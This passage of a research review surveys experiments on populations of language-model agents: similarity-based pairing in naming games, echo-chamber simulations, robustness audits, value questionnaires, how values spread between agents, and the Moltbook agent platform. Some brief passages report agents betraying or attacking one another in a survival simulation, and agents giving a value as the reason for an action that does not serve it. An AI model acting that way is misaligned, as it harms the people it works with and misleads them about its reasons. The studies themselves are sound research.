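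Whether this happens depends on how far apart the defaults of real models are. In the fits by Probine and colleagues, all three models leaned the same way on every topic, and the largest difference between two defaults was 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1. Further training can create opposing defaults. Brockers and colleagues trained five versions of Mixtral, each on 725 Telegram messages about climate change that expressed one level of agreement. The defaults followed the training, and the version trained on strong disagreement leaned against the scientific consensus, unlike any of the ordinary models. A platform where companies or users bring their own specially trained agents could contain such differences. The convergence that Djurdjevac Conrad, Probine, Fadel and their colleagues observed is weak evidence about such a population, because they filled each group with copies of one model.

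## Experiments that pair language-model agents by similarity

In most of the experiments above, agents read everyone's posts or a random selection of them, and their views usually moved closer together. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) instead had software choose each agent's partner by similarity. The agents had no assigned stances and were explicitly told to agree, yet most populations stayed divided.

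### Ten agents and ten invented labels

The experiment is a naming game, a standard way to study how a group settles on a shared word. In each of 200 rounds, the software pairs up ten agents, and each agent picks one of ten invented labels, such as "sol", "vel" or "mur", before seeing its partner's choice. Both score a point if the labels match. Each agent's prompt contains an instruction to pick the same label as its partner and a list of its most recent meetings, with both labels and the result. No label is better than another, so a shared label must come from the agents' influence on one another or from a shared preference.

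The models have open weights, so Saab and Abdallah could read off the probability that each agent gives to each label. They compared two agents by the Jensen–Shannon distance between these probabilities:

$$D(p,q)=\sqrt{\frac12\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\frac12\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}},\qquad m_k=\frac{p_k+q_k}{2}$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the probabilities that the two agents give to label k. The distance is 0 if the agents' probabilities match for every label and about 0.83 if the agents have no label in common. For example, an agent that gives "sol" 90 per cent and "vel" 10 per cent is 0.18 away from one that splits 70 to 30, 0.32 from one that splits evenly, and 0.61 from one that splits 10 to 90.

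The similarity filter lets two agents meet only if the distance between them in the previous round was no greater than a threshold. This works much like a confidence bound, except that the software applies it and the agents do not know about it. At the usual threshold of 0.25, the first agent in the example could meet only the one that splits 70 to 30. Any two agents may meet in the first round, but in later rounds an agent without an eligible partner sits out. Even agents that favour the same label can be too far apart to meet. If one gives "sol" 95 per cent and the other gives it 60 per cent, with the rest on "vel", their distance is 0.31.

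Once groups have formed, the filter can prevent all meetings between them. If the centres of two groups are 0.6 apart and every member is within 0.1 of its own centre, agents from different groups are at least 0.4 apart. A threshold of 0.25 then rules out every meeting between the groups.

### Who takes part and who meets whom

The main population had ten agents: three copies each of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2-7B, and two each of Yi-1.5-6B and TinyLlama-1.1B. Saab and Abdallah ran 189 trials, covering seven thresholds, three memory lengths (0, 3 and 10 meetings), three levels of randomness in the agents' choices, and three random seeds. In 21 trials, all ten agents chose the same label in the last round.

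The threshold determines which agents meet and leaves some with nobody to meet. To separate these effects, Saab and Abdallah replayed each run with the same agents taking part in each round as before, but paired them at random. The number of runs ending in agreement rose to 31, and only the choice of partners could have caused a systematic difference. In a second control, they kept only the number of meetings per round and drew the participants at random from all ten agents. This control differed from the first only in how evenly the meetings were spread among the agents, and 78 runs ended in agreement.

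None of these runs ended in agreement if agents had no memory. The 126 runs with memory look very different from one seed to another:

| How agents met | Agreed in last round, first seed (42 runs) | Agreed in last round, other two seeds (84 runs) | Agreed throughout last 20 rounds, all seeds (126 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Same participants, random partners | 31 | 0 | 28 |
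| Same number of meetings, spread over everyone | 26 | 52 | 63 |

With the first seed, every agent had a partner in every round, so both controls simply paired agents at random, and the difference between 31 and 26 is due to chance. The rise from 21 to 31 is therefore weak evidence by itself. The contrast is much clearer for lasting agreement, which never occurred under the threshold but did in 28 runs when the same participants met at random.

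With the other two seeds, the threshold allowed only about 1.7 of five possible meetings per round, and at least one agent sat out every round after the first. Shuffling partners among the remaining agents could not bring the excluded ones into agreement. Spreading the same number of meetings across all agents produced agreement in 52 of 84 runs. A similarity filter can thus divide a population by leaving some agents without contacts.

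Pairing agents by similarity can also prevent agreement when every agent has a partner. Saab and Abdallah paired all ten agents in every round, choosing the five pairs with the smallest total distance. None of the 27 runs reached agreement, even for a single round. However, this filter was very strict. In the runs with memory, partners were on average only about 0.025 apart, a tenth of the usual threshold, so a milder preference for similar partners might have a weaker effect.

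The best-controlled comparison used ten copies of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. When agents with memory were paired by similarity, every agent found a partner in every round at all seven thresholds, but none of the 126 runs ever reached agreement. Under random pairing, all 18 runs reached agreement and were in agreement throughout the last 20 rounds. The model and the number of meetings were the same, so the choice of partners must explain the difference.

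In the mixed population, agents might have stayed apart because each model has its own default preference for certain labels. Saab and Abdallah measured these preferences in agents with no history and removed them from the distances used for pairing. Still, none of 189 runs reached agreement, so the defaults cannot be the whole explanation. The change also cut the number of meetings in runs with memory by about two fifths, so the result does not show how much the defaults contributed.

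Saab and Abdallah also ran a simple bounded-confidence version of the game without language models. It ended with exactly the same mix of labels as a group of agents that never learn. The confidence bound probably blocked all influence between agents, so this run is not a useful test of how well bounded-confidence models describe the language-model agents.

### Memory and the choice of model

Memory was necessary for agreement even when agents met at random. Without it, none of 45 random-pairing runs with five models ended in agreement. With a memory of 3 or 10 meetings, all 90 runs reached agreement at least once. The agents also needed to see what their partners had chosen. When Saab and Abdallah hid the partners' labels but still showed whether each meeting had been a match, the agents never reached full agreement.

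More memory did not always help agents agree. With random pairing, ten copies of Qwen2.5-14B ended in agreement in five of nine runs when they remembered 3 meetings, but in only one of nine when they remembered 10. Across 72 runs with memory and without the similarity filter, this model always reached agreement but also lost it at least once in every run. Qwen2.5-32B also reached agreement in every run, but lost it in only three. In the HK and DW models without noise, by contrast, agents who all share an opinion always keep it.

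One likely reason the 14B agents kept losing agreement is that the model weights its latest meeting heavily. Saab and Abdallah showed single agents two records of one label followed by a newer record of another. The 14B model favoured the newer label in 92 per cent of tests, against 25 per cent for the 32B model. A single mismatch can therefore set off further switching. But when they planted such records in populations that already agreed, the populations always recovered, so this weighting does not fully explain the loss of agreement.

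Groups generally failed to agree under the threshold, but ten copies of TinyLlama ended in agreement in 45 of 189 runs, compared with one for Yi and none for Qwen2.5-14B or 32B. Saab and Abdallah suggest that TinyLlama agents' memories drew their preferences together before the groups had moved out of range of each other. It may also have helped that TinyLlama agents start out undecided between several labels, while Qwen2.5 agents start out nearly certain of one. However, Yi agents start out about as undecided as TinyLlama agents and almost always stayed divided.

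### When contact does not bring agreement

Saab and Abdallah also tested ways to bring different groups together in the main mixed population. One method gave priority to pairs from different preference groups, and another to pairs that had just chosen different labels. Both paired any remaining agents at random. When agents had memory, each method led to agreement in 14 of 18 runs. A third method, which favored partners at a moderate distance (between 0.05 and 0.50), led to agreement in only 3. This rose to 11 after the researchers removed the models' default preferences from the distances, probably because those defaults had put many useful pairs outside the chosen range.

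Among copies of Qwen2.5-32B, random pairing worked just as well as these methods. In mixed populations of 20 and 50 agents, all 12 runs using the first two methods reached full agreement at some point, but only three ended with it. Larger groups may need more than 200 rounds.

Some mixtures of models stayed divided despite frequent contact. One population had three copies each of Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of Yi and two of TinyLlama. Under random pairing and the two successful methods, all nine runs ended with the two Yi agents on "vel" and the other eight on "sol". For each method, Saab and Abdallah counted about a thousand occasions on which an agent of another model showed a Yi agent a different label, and about as many with the roles reversed. Yi agents adopted the other label at most 3 per cent of the time, and the other agents adopted Yi's at most 5.7 per cent.

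Ten copies of Yi agreed among themselves in all 18 runs when the software gave priority to pairs from different groups. In tests on single agents, the models responded differently to the same evidence. After three records of "sol", the Qwen2.5 models and TinyLlama always favoured "sol", but Yi did so in only half of the tests. After three records of "vel", the Qwen2.5 models always favoured "vel", Yi usually did, and TinyLlama never did.

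The division between the two groups follows model families, and distance alone does not explain it. Someone who saw only the final labels could easily mistake it for bounded confidence, because the groups meet often and barely influence each other. The make-up of a population can therefore matter as much as its contacts. When two TinyLlama agents joined eight Qwen2.5 agents of three sizes, random pairing led to lasting agreement in all three runs. With two Yi agents instead, all three runs reached agreement at some point, but only one ended in agreement and none maintained it throughout the last 20 rounds.

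Agreement is also not always an improvement. Saab and Abdallah gave groups of six Qwen2.5-7B agents 100 difficult multiple-choice questions and let them see each other's answers:

| Pairing | Average accuracy | All agree on the right answer | All agree on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33.9% | 13.8% | 27.8% |
| Similarity threshold | 33.3% | 8.0% | 18.0% |

Random contact made the groups more uniform but barely more accurate. The groups agreed on a wrong answer twice as often as on the right one. If agents serve as independent checks on one another, keeping some of them apart could help.

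Invented labels make the effect of contact easy to isolate, but they leave out much of what makes something a value. An agent has no reason to defend "sol" and earns points for giving it up. On a moral question, the same agent might have a strong default and arguments to support it, and it would not be rewarded for agreeing. A value should also affect an agent's behaviour in many tasks, whereas its label affects nothing else it does. "Sol" and "vel" have no halfway point, so agents must switch labels where agents in the HK and DW models would compromise. The experiment shows that similarity pairing can divide agents who start without assigned camps and are trying to agree. It provides no evidence on whether agents with different values would converge if they met.

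### Similar, random and opposing views

Other experiments give agents opinions on a stated issue. In *Decoding Echo Chambers* (2025), Chenxi Wang and colleagues placed language-model agents on social networks where each agent mostly read neighbours with similar beliefs. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues rebuilt this simulation with GPT-4o-mini so that they could change one part at a time. They measured polarization as the variance of beliefs and calculated how strongly an agent's belief correlated with its neighbours' beliefs.

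On a network with a few very well-connected agents, the replication came close to the original. The variance rose by 0.590, against 0.584 in the original, and the correlation by 0.579, against 0.670. On a randomly linked network, the variance rose by 0.460, about half the original's 0.936. Sarangi and colleagues also ran the original code and again got different numbers with the same general trends.

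They then changed only which neighbours' opinions the agents read, using the first network:

| | Start | Similar views | Random views | Opposing views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of beliefs | 2.13 | 2.72 | 2.43 | 1.80 |
| Correlation with neighbours | −0.20 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Variance rose by 0.59 when agents read similar views and by 0.30 when they read the views of random neighbours. About half of the increase therefore occurred without a similarity filter. Without the random condition, all of it would have appeared to come from the filter. Variance fell below its starting level only when agents read opposing views.

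The correlation with neighbours rose by about the same amount in all three conditions. Agents in this simulation read only their neighbours, so any influence that draws them together tends to make neighbours more alike, with or without a similarity filter.

Sarangi and colleagues also let agents post, reply and repost as on a social media site, and compared two memory designs. In the original design, the agent summarizes recent posts and merges the summary into a long-term memory. The simpler design just stores what the agent has seen. They ran each with and without a reminder of the agent's own last stated belief:

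| Memory | Reminder | Variance, GPT-4o-mini | Correlation, GPT-4o-mini | Variance, Qwen3.5-4B | Correlation, Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Yes | 2.99 | 0.41 | 2.61 | −0.11 |
| Summaries | No | 2.70 | 0.30 | 2.49 | −0.11 |
| Simple | Yes | 2.64 | 0.19 | 2.44 | 0.03 |
| Simple | No | 2.39 | 0.12 | 2.30 | 0.03 |

Both the summaries and the reminder were associated with greater polarization. The reminder left agents further apart, whereas in an averaging model it would only have slowed agreement. Polarization may have increased because an agent that repeatedly summarizes its experience and rereads its own view builds up a more one-sided account of the issue.

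Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Qwen3.5-4B removed the local camps. The Qwen agents still became more polarized than at the start, but their beliefs were almost unrelated to their neighbours'. Whether the agents formed echo chambers in the usual sense, neighbourhoods of like-minded agents, therefore depended on both the language model and what the agents read.

### Networks that start out divided

A similarity filter may also act only once, when agents first form their links. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, built networks of 100 agents this way. They added agents one at a time, and each newcomer chose its contacts with probability proportional to

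$$h\times(\text{number of links}) \quad\text{or}\quad (1-h)\times(\text{number of links})$$

The first expression applies to agents on the newcomer's own side and the second to agents on the other side. With h at 0.75, a newcomer is three times as likely to choose an agent from its own side as an equally well-connected one from the other. With h at 1, it chooses only agents from its own side. The links stay the same when opinions change.

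The agents debated the ship of Theseus, as in an earlier experiment by Cau and others. Half started at "strongly agree" that it stays the same ship and half at "strongly disagree", the two ends of a seven-point scale. In every round, each agent heard an argument from a random neighbour, then moved one point toward the neighbour if it accepted the argument and one point away if it rejected it. This rule builds repulsion into the experiment, and Cau and colleagues did not test a version without it.

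Llama 3.2 3B agents responded strongly to the network. With h at 0.25 or below, most moved to the agreeing side within about 20 rounds. The shift was slower at 0.5 and 0.75, and at 1 several different opinions remained after 100 rounds. Some agents still changed their opinions at h = 1. Two agents with the same opinion cannot move each other under the rule, so a few links between the camps had probably survived. Gemma 3 4B agents hardly moved on any network, so the effect of contact depended on the model.

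Gemma agents did change their opinions once their prompts described the spread of opinions among their neighbours. Starting from an even split, they shifted toward agreement on the more mixed networks and stayed divided at h = 1. Agents running either model were most likely to change their opinions when most of their neighbours were closer to the view they were hearing. This looks more like majority pressure than a confidence bound, since neighbours other than the one speaking affected the outcome.

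More contact did not produce compromise either. In another condition, only 10 of the 100 agents started on the agreeing side. When Llama agents knew their neighbours' opinions, this minority won over most of the population at every setting of h up to 0.75. The original majority persisted only at h = 1. With contact, the population moved toward the answer that the model accepts most readily, consistent with the model defaults and the tendency to agree described above. Each condition had ten runs, but each value of h had only one network, so some of the differences between settings may come from the particular networks.

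Assigned stances let researchers use meaningful questions, but they weaken the link to values in another way. The software stored each agent's opinion as a number and wrote it into the prompt before every debate, so Gemma's stability may mean only that the model followed its prompt. Because the two camps existed from the start, such experiments can test whether an existing division persists when agents debate, but they cannot show agents with similar values growing apart. Cau and colleagues also did not check whether agents that changed sides would act differently.

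### Recommended links and recommended posts

Platforms can suggest new contacts or show users posts from strangers. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) compared these two approaches in populations of 100 agents, using GPT-4.1-mini in the main experiments. The agents discussed remote work and held opinions from −1 to 1. In each of 200 steps, one agent wrote a post and its readers could change their opinions.

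The researchers either added 200 links before the discussion or showed each post to four extra readers. They chose the new contacts by the share of acquaintances two agents had in common, or by a random walk through the network that favoured links between agents with similar opinions. In the second method, the weight of a link is

$$w(u,v)=1-\frac{|x_u-x_v|}{2}$$

before scaling, where $x_u$ and $x_v$ are the opinions of the two agents. A link between agents 0.2 apart has a weight of 0.9, and one between agents 1.8 apart a weight of 0.1.

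Without recommendations, the final variance of opinions was 0.64. Recommendations raised it by 0.05 (new links based on shared acquaintances) to 0.12 (extra posts chosen by the opinion-weighted walk), but they also gave each post nearly twice as many readers. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues stopped each run after the same total number of readings, the increases shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. None of the four methods picked contacts at random, so it is unclear whether similarity caused the remaining increase. A random-contact condition would be especially useful here, given the rise under random exposure in the EASE replication.

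The agents also had no memory of earlier posts and accepted every recommendation. On a real platform, agents might ignore recommended strangers, which would weaken the effect, or keep returning to those they agreed with, which could strengthen it.

The same researchers tested three models to measure how a single agent responds to opinions at different distances from its own. An agent was most likely to change its opinion when the sender's was 0.4 to 0.6 away, and less likely at greater distances. At the maximum distance of 2, between 8 and 24 per cent of agents still changed. These agents were at the end of the scale and could move only inward, so every change was toward the sender. As in the experiments on people, influence weakened with distance but did not stop.

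But repulsion was more common than among the Groningen students. After receiving a post from the other side, 27 to 40 per cent of agents moved further toward their own side. Wording also affected the agents' responses, as it had among the Dutch Facebook users. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues added a dismissive sentence to a post without changing its stance, the average shift toward the sender fell from 0.23 to 0.06.

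### How much depends on small design choices

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how easily such results change by varying one design choice at a time and running each version 30 times. Their most striking result came from a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers described the same strategic character in either a paragraph or a bulleted list, and GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list. The gap was about as large in Claude Haiku 4.5, but 36 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 point in DeepSeek-V3.2, so checking one model can miss a serious problem in another.

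Ye and colleagues also simulated an echo chamber of 100 agents with fixed stances on regulating AI, and recorded whose posts the agents replied to or reposted. Starting with slightly more links between like-minded agents raised the share of interactions within the same side from 46 to 54 per cent. If an echo chamber is defined as a majority of such interactions, only the second network qualifies. Showing agents ten recommended posts instead of five raised the share from 54 to 57 per cent, while changing the length of memory had no measurable effect.

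Ye and colleagues distinguish changes to the situation itself, such as a more divided network, from changes in how the prompt presents the same situation. Sensitivity to the situation is not a flaw, because it shows where a result applies, but a result that changes with the presentation may only reflect the prompt's wording. They did not vary the format of the personas in the echo-chamber simulation. Because the stances never changed, their audit tests who talks to whom but not whether opinions move apart.

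Design choices can hide an effect as well as create one. In another simulation, Sarangi and colleagues limited agents to 12 actions per step and found that a recommended feed made them no more active than a chronological one, because the agents were already close to the limit. With a limit of 20, agents took 16.9 actions on average with one of the recommended feeds and 15.6 with the chronological feed. The difference disappeared when agents were prompted to act realistically and reason first, which reduced their activity to about two actions with either feed.

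By these standards, the naming-game experiment is fairly well tested. Saab and Abdallah varied the threshold, the number of labels, the population size and the language model. Agreement was less common under the similarity threshold than under random pairing in every model they tested with both, including TinyLlama. But they used only three seeds and one wording of the instructions, and all 21 agreements in the main population came from a single seed. The evidence that similarity pairing makes agreement less likely is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate of agreement, such as 21 in 189, which a fourth seed could change considerably.

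## Value questionnaires given to interacting agents

Most agents in the experiments above held an opinion on a single issue, such as electric-car subsidies, or chose among meaningless labels. A value is broader, in that someone who puts security first will tend to do so on migration, savings and policing. Researchers therefore measure values with questionnaires that cover many topics and combine the answers into a value profile. Several studies in 2026 applied these questionnaires, or the categories behind them, to language-model agents.

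### From answers to a profile

The seventh wave of the World Values Survey included about 290 questions and covered some 90,000 people in 66 countries. Ten of the questions determine a person's position on two axes. One axis runs from traditional values, which centre on religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values, which centre on science and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, trust and participation. Two axes are easy to map, but people at the same point may still disagree on most of the other questions.

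The psychologist Shalom Schwartz instead distinguished ten basic values, including power, benevolence and tradition. The Schwartz Value Survey divides these into 56 more specific values. In a shorter instrument, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read descriptions of imaginary people and rate how similar they are to each. Researchers often subtract a respondent's average rating from every score so that a habit of giving high ratings is not mistaken for a difference in values. An agent that rates benevolence 6 and power 4 then has the same profile as one that rates them 4 and 2.

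Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, measured the distance between two profiles x and y as

$$D(x,y)=100\times\frac{\sqrt{\sum_k (x_k-y_k)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_k \Delta_k^2}}$$

where $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the two answers to question k and $\Delta_k$ is the largest possible difference on it. On three four-point questions, the answers (1, 4, 2) and (2, 4, 4) are 43 apart, and opposite answers to everything are 100 apart.

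Xu and colleagues told five agents to answer 223 survey questions as people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. The most common human answers in those countries are 44.1 points apart on average. When a single language model played all five roles, the best of the 18 tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached only 36.1, and the average was about 29. Chance variation in a model's answers can alone produce scores between 7 and 15. Using different models for different countries hardly helped, since the most diverse of nearly 1.9 million combinations gained only 1.65 points.

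When agents saw the other four agents' answers before giving their own, diversity fell in every system tested, by 1.27 points on average. Four more rounds did not restore it. The drop was small, but it is evidence against the idea that meeting outsiders makes agents emphasize what sets their own group apart.

The average distance between pairs of agents cannot reveal clusters, however. Four agents who answer 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5 on one question have the same average distance as four who answer 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, but only the first group forms two clusters.

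### A society of survey respondents

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* followed agents through repeated conversations. The researchers turned about 1,200 survey respondents from eight cultural regions into personas. Each prompt contained a short biography, a position on the two axes based on the respondent's real answers, and a randomly chosen style of arguing. Agents with similar occupations then discussed topics such as irrigation limits or the retirement age. The software paired them at random across cultures, without a similarity filter. Each agent had about six conversations and kept a summary of each.

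Another language model read the agents' conversations and rated each agent on both axes; the agents did not fill in a questionnaire afterwards. The strict criterion required an agent assigned traditional values to sound traditional, while the lenient one also allowed it to sound balanced.

| | Assigned | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed assigned values in first two conversations, strict | – | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
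| Expressed assigned values in first two conversations, lenient | – | 52.5% | 47.5% | 37.1% |
| Drifted later, strict | – | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Drifted later, lenient | – | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Share with traditional and survival values at the end | 10.3% | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Share balanced on both axes at the end | 19.8% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |

Few agents drifted, yet the population ended far from its assigned values, because the two measurements have different starting points. Both use an agent's whole history, but drift compares it with the agent's first two conversations, while the population shift compares it with the assigned profile. An agent that should be balanced but stresses security from its first conversation onward therefore contributes to the shift without drifting. Among Gemini agents, the share with traditional and survival values rose by 27 percentage points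 while fewer than 4 per cent of agents drifted, so most of the change was present from the first conversations.

The agents largely shared the shift and did not split into camps. In all three models, the largest shift was from traditional values with a balanced position on the second axis to traditional and survival values. Several rare combinations also became more common, including secular and survival values, so the agents did not all move to one point. The model default is a likely cause. The topics may also have contributed, since arguments about water, wages and pensions naturally concern economic security.

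The low drift figures are weaker evidence of stable values than they appear. The prompt repeated each agent's assigned values at every turn and described values as "deeply ingrained" and slow to change. The judging model rated the first two conversations and the whole history in a single answer, and those two conversations make up about a third of the history. The model's ratings agreed only moderately with those of two human readers (0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

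The biographies seem to have weakened the influence of the assigned values. In a smaller run with 82 personas and no biographical details, the share of GPT-4o agents that met the strict criterion rose to 71 per cent. Unlike the main sample, this one covered all combinations of values evenly, so the two figures are not fully comparable. Drift was slightly higher, at 3.7 per cent, but that is only three agents.

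### How closely answers follow those of peers

Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured influence on each of Schwartz's 56 values separately. They wrote ten yes-or-no questions per value, such as whether everyone should have the same opportunities. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 10, with the scale reversed for questions where "yes" meant rejecting the value. The agent under test read answers from five peers, some of which had prompts to endorse or reject the value strongly. Liu and colleagues then fitted a straight line,

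$$y=\beta\bar{x}+c$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the peers' average score, y is the agent's own score and c is a constant. The slope β shows how far the agent follows its peers. If β is 0.5 and the peers' average rises from 4 to 8, the agent's score rises by 2.

For Qwen3-8B, β averaged 0.56 and varied widely between values:

| Basic value | Examples from the survey | Average β |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | An exciting life, daring | 0.70 |
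| Tradition | Devout, humble | 0.68 |
| Achievement | Successful, ambitious | 0.63 |
| Security | Family security, social order | 0.62 |
| Self-direction | Freedom, curious | 0.62 |
| Power | Wealth, authority | 0.60 |
| Conformity | Obedient, polite | 0.48 |
| Benevolence | Honest, forgiving | 0.47 |
| Universalism | Equality, social justice | 0.42 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure, enjoying life | 0.42 |

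Among the 56 specific values, preserving one's public image (1.05) and detachment from worldly concerns (0.99) had the highest slopes. The average slope across all values varied by model, from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. The ranking of individual values is less certain, because when Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement with new questions, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.60.

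These results give little support to a narrow confidence bound. Prompts pushed the altered peers toward 10 if an agent scored below 6 without pressure, and toward 0 otherwise. The target was therefore more than 4 points from the agent's own score on a ten-point scale, yet agents still moved toward the peers on most values. But the prompt told each agent to examine the other answers and give an "updated answer", which encouraged it to change its score. The peers' average also depends on both how many peers held a distant view and how distant that view was, so the experiment cannot show whether influence weakens with distance.

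The agent's score moved partly because the agent deferred to a confident tone. On ten of the values, Liu and colleagues replaced the value-laden peers with peers that spoke assertively but had no instruction about the value. The agent's score still varied by 1.9 points, compared with 6.1 in the original version.

Like a shared model default, the fitted line brings isolated groups closer together when β is below 1. Two groups of identical agents that never read each other both move toward the same score, c/(1 − β), wherever they start. With β at 0.56, a 6-point gap shrinks to about 0.3 in five rounds, while with β at 0.99 it is still 5.7. A filter could therefore keep copies of one model apart for long only on values where β is close to 1, unless something else stops their scores from converging. Memory might do this, as in the naming game, but the agents in *ValueFlow* saw no record of their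 own earlier answers.

### How a disturbance spreads

The same arithmetic predicts how long a disturbance lasts. Liu and colleagues arranged agents in layers of five, had each agent read everyone in the previous layer, and altered only the first layer. If each layer passes on a share β of the change, five further layers leave 90 per cent of it when β is 0.98, 7 per cent when β is 0.59 and 0.2 per cent when β is 0.28. The simulations followed this order, with the change persisting for the value with the highest β and soon disappearing for the one with the lowest.

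To compare networks, they divided the average change in the final agents' scores by the change they had tried to cause at one agent. For example, if they tried to push an agent from 4 to 10 and the final agents moved by 0.6 on average, the result was 0.1. Altering a central agent had more effect than altering one at the edge, and an agent that also read many unaltered peers passed on less. In one set of 60 tests the average result was 0.10, but the most affected agent averaged 0.20 and exceeded 0.3 in a quarter of the tests. A simple formula based on β and the links between agents explained only 12 per cent of the variation, so a network map is a poor guide to where a value will spread.

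Liu and colleagues also tested a chain of three agents that planned, drafted and revised an opinion piece. They told only the planner to value detachment, and the other two agents did not see this instruction. On a scale from 1 to 7, the text's endorsement of detachment rose from 3 to 7 in the outline and was still 6.9 in the final version. The other two agents were supposed to develop the outline and polish the draft, so they may have passed the value on without adopting it. Their answers on an unrelated topic would have been a better test of whether they had adopted it.

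### What would count as a value cluster

Evidence that similarity filtering had produced groups with different values would need to meet four conditions:

- **Separation on several values.** The groups' profiles should differ on several questions, by more than the members differ among themselves and by more than one agent's answers vary when it repeats the questionnaire. A difference on one question may only reflect its wording.
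- **Persistence after contact resumes.** If the groups merge soon after the filter is lifted, the filter was holding them apart and the agents had not acquired lasting differences.
- **A difference in conduct.** The groups should make different choices in tasks that do not mention the questionnaire or the values.
- **No such groups without the filter.** If the same agents start again with random contacts and still divide, the cause is more likely to be their models or their instructions.

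The filter must therefore be necessary for the groups to form but not for them to last. Neither of the two studies was designed to test this, and neither found such groups:

| Condition | *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* | *ValueFlow* |
|---|---|---|
| Separation on several values | Two axes; the prompts assigned the differences | One value at a time; no separate groups |
| Persistence after contact resumes | Contact never stopped; little drift, but the prompts kept restating the values | Not tested; the effect of altered peers faded on some values and lasted on others |
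| Difference in conduct | Conversations only | Answers, and one writing task |
| No groups without the filter | No filter to remove | No filter to remove |

A suitable experiment would run the same agents once with a permanent filter, once with a filter that is lifted halfway through, and once with random contacts throughout. The agents would need to answer a questionnaire and carry out unrelated tasks before and after the halfway point.

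### Stated values and conduct

Questionnaire answers are a poor substitute for the tasks in such an experiment. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the Portrait Values Questionnaire and then 3,000 real dilemmas from Reddit. For each dilemma, the models chose among actions that each represented a different Schwartz value. This gave every model two profiles of ten numbers, one from its ratings and one from its choices. The correlation between the two profiles averaged 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people. Two groups of agents could therefore score differently on the questionnaire and still choose alike.

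The ten models' choice profiles were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99, while correlations between people's profiles ranged widely. Some of this difference is due to chance, which affects the human profiles much more because each person answered only about a hundred questions and each model answered thousands. Two models with the same overall profile may still choose differently in particular dilemmas.

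Agents can also give a value as the reason for an action that does not serve it. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) gave web-browsing agents different values and found that their behaviour on the same task usually differed accordingly. Sometimes, however, an agent cited its value but followed a generic cue, for example by giving universalism as its reason for clicking on discounts.

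In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) judged models' values from their actions. They built 4,335 tasks in which an agent with software tools has to favour one value over another, although the instructions never mention the conflict. A model's priorities in these tasks often differed from its answers to multiple-choice versions of the same items. The 14 models had broadly similar priorities. For example, 13 ranked privacy last or second to last among 14 everyday values.

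The software running a model greatly affected its scores. When Dong and colleagues moved GPT-5.4 from a basic setup to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model's score for discomfort with ambiguity rose from 4.1 to 8.5. The same change could move two models' scores in opposite directions. Two groups of agents on a platform might therefore act on different values because their owners use different software, even if the agents had never influenced one another.

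*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest link between values and behaviour in a community. The researchers simulated 25 GPT-4o agents that had to earn resources to survive and could share with or attack one another. They used prompts to strengthen or weaken one of Schwartz's values at a time, and confirmed the change with questionnaires. Strengthening the value of power was closely associated with betrayal (correlation 0.87), and weakening benevolence made the population collapse quickly. The population's prospects changed abruptly once about a quarter of the agents had weakened benevolence, so even a minority with different values could greatly affect the whole community.

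Another language model labelled the agents' behaviour. The agents competed for scarce resources, which makes cooperation unusually important. The prompts supplied the agents' values, so those that betrayed others may have been following instructions. The experiment gives a reason to care whether groups with different values form, but it does not show that contact between similar agents would create such groups.

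## Observations of public platforms for AI agents

In most of the experiments above, researchers wrote the agents' instructions and decided how they would interact. On a public platform, thousands of owners configure the agents, and researchers see little more than the text the agents produce. The best-studied platform is Moltbook, a forum for AI agents modelled on Reddit, which opened on 28 January 2026 and drew wide attention within days.

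### Who runs the agents and what reaches them

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, open-source agent software that people install on their own computers. Users create an agent and then direct it to join (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and works through it. It looks at the feed, may comment on a post or write its own, and then stops until the next round. The feed ranks posts by votes, and forums called submolts divide them by subject. Neither compares a post with the agent's views, so Moltbook has no obvious similarity filter beyond the choice of forum.

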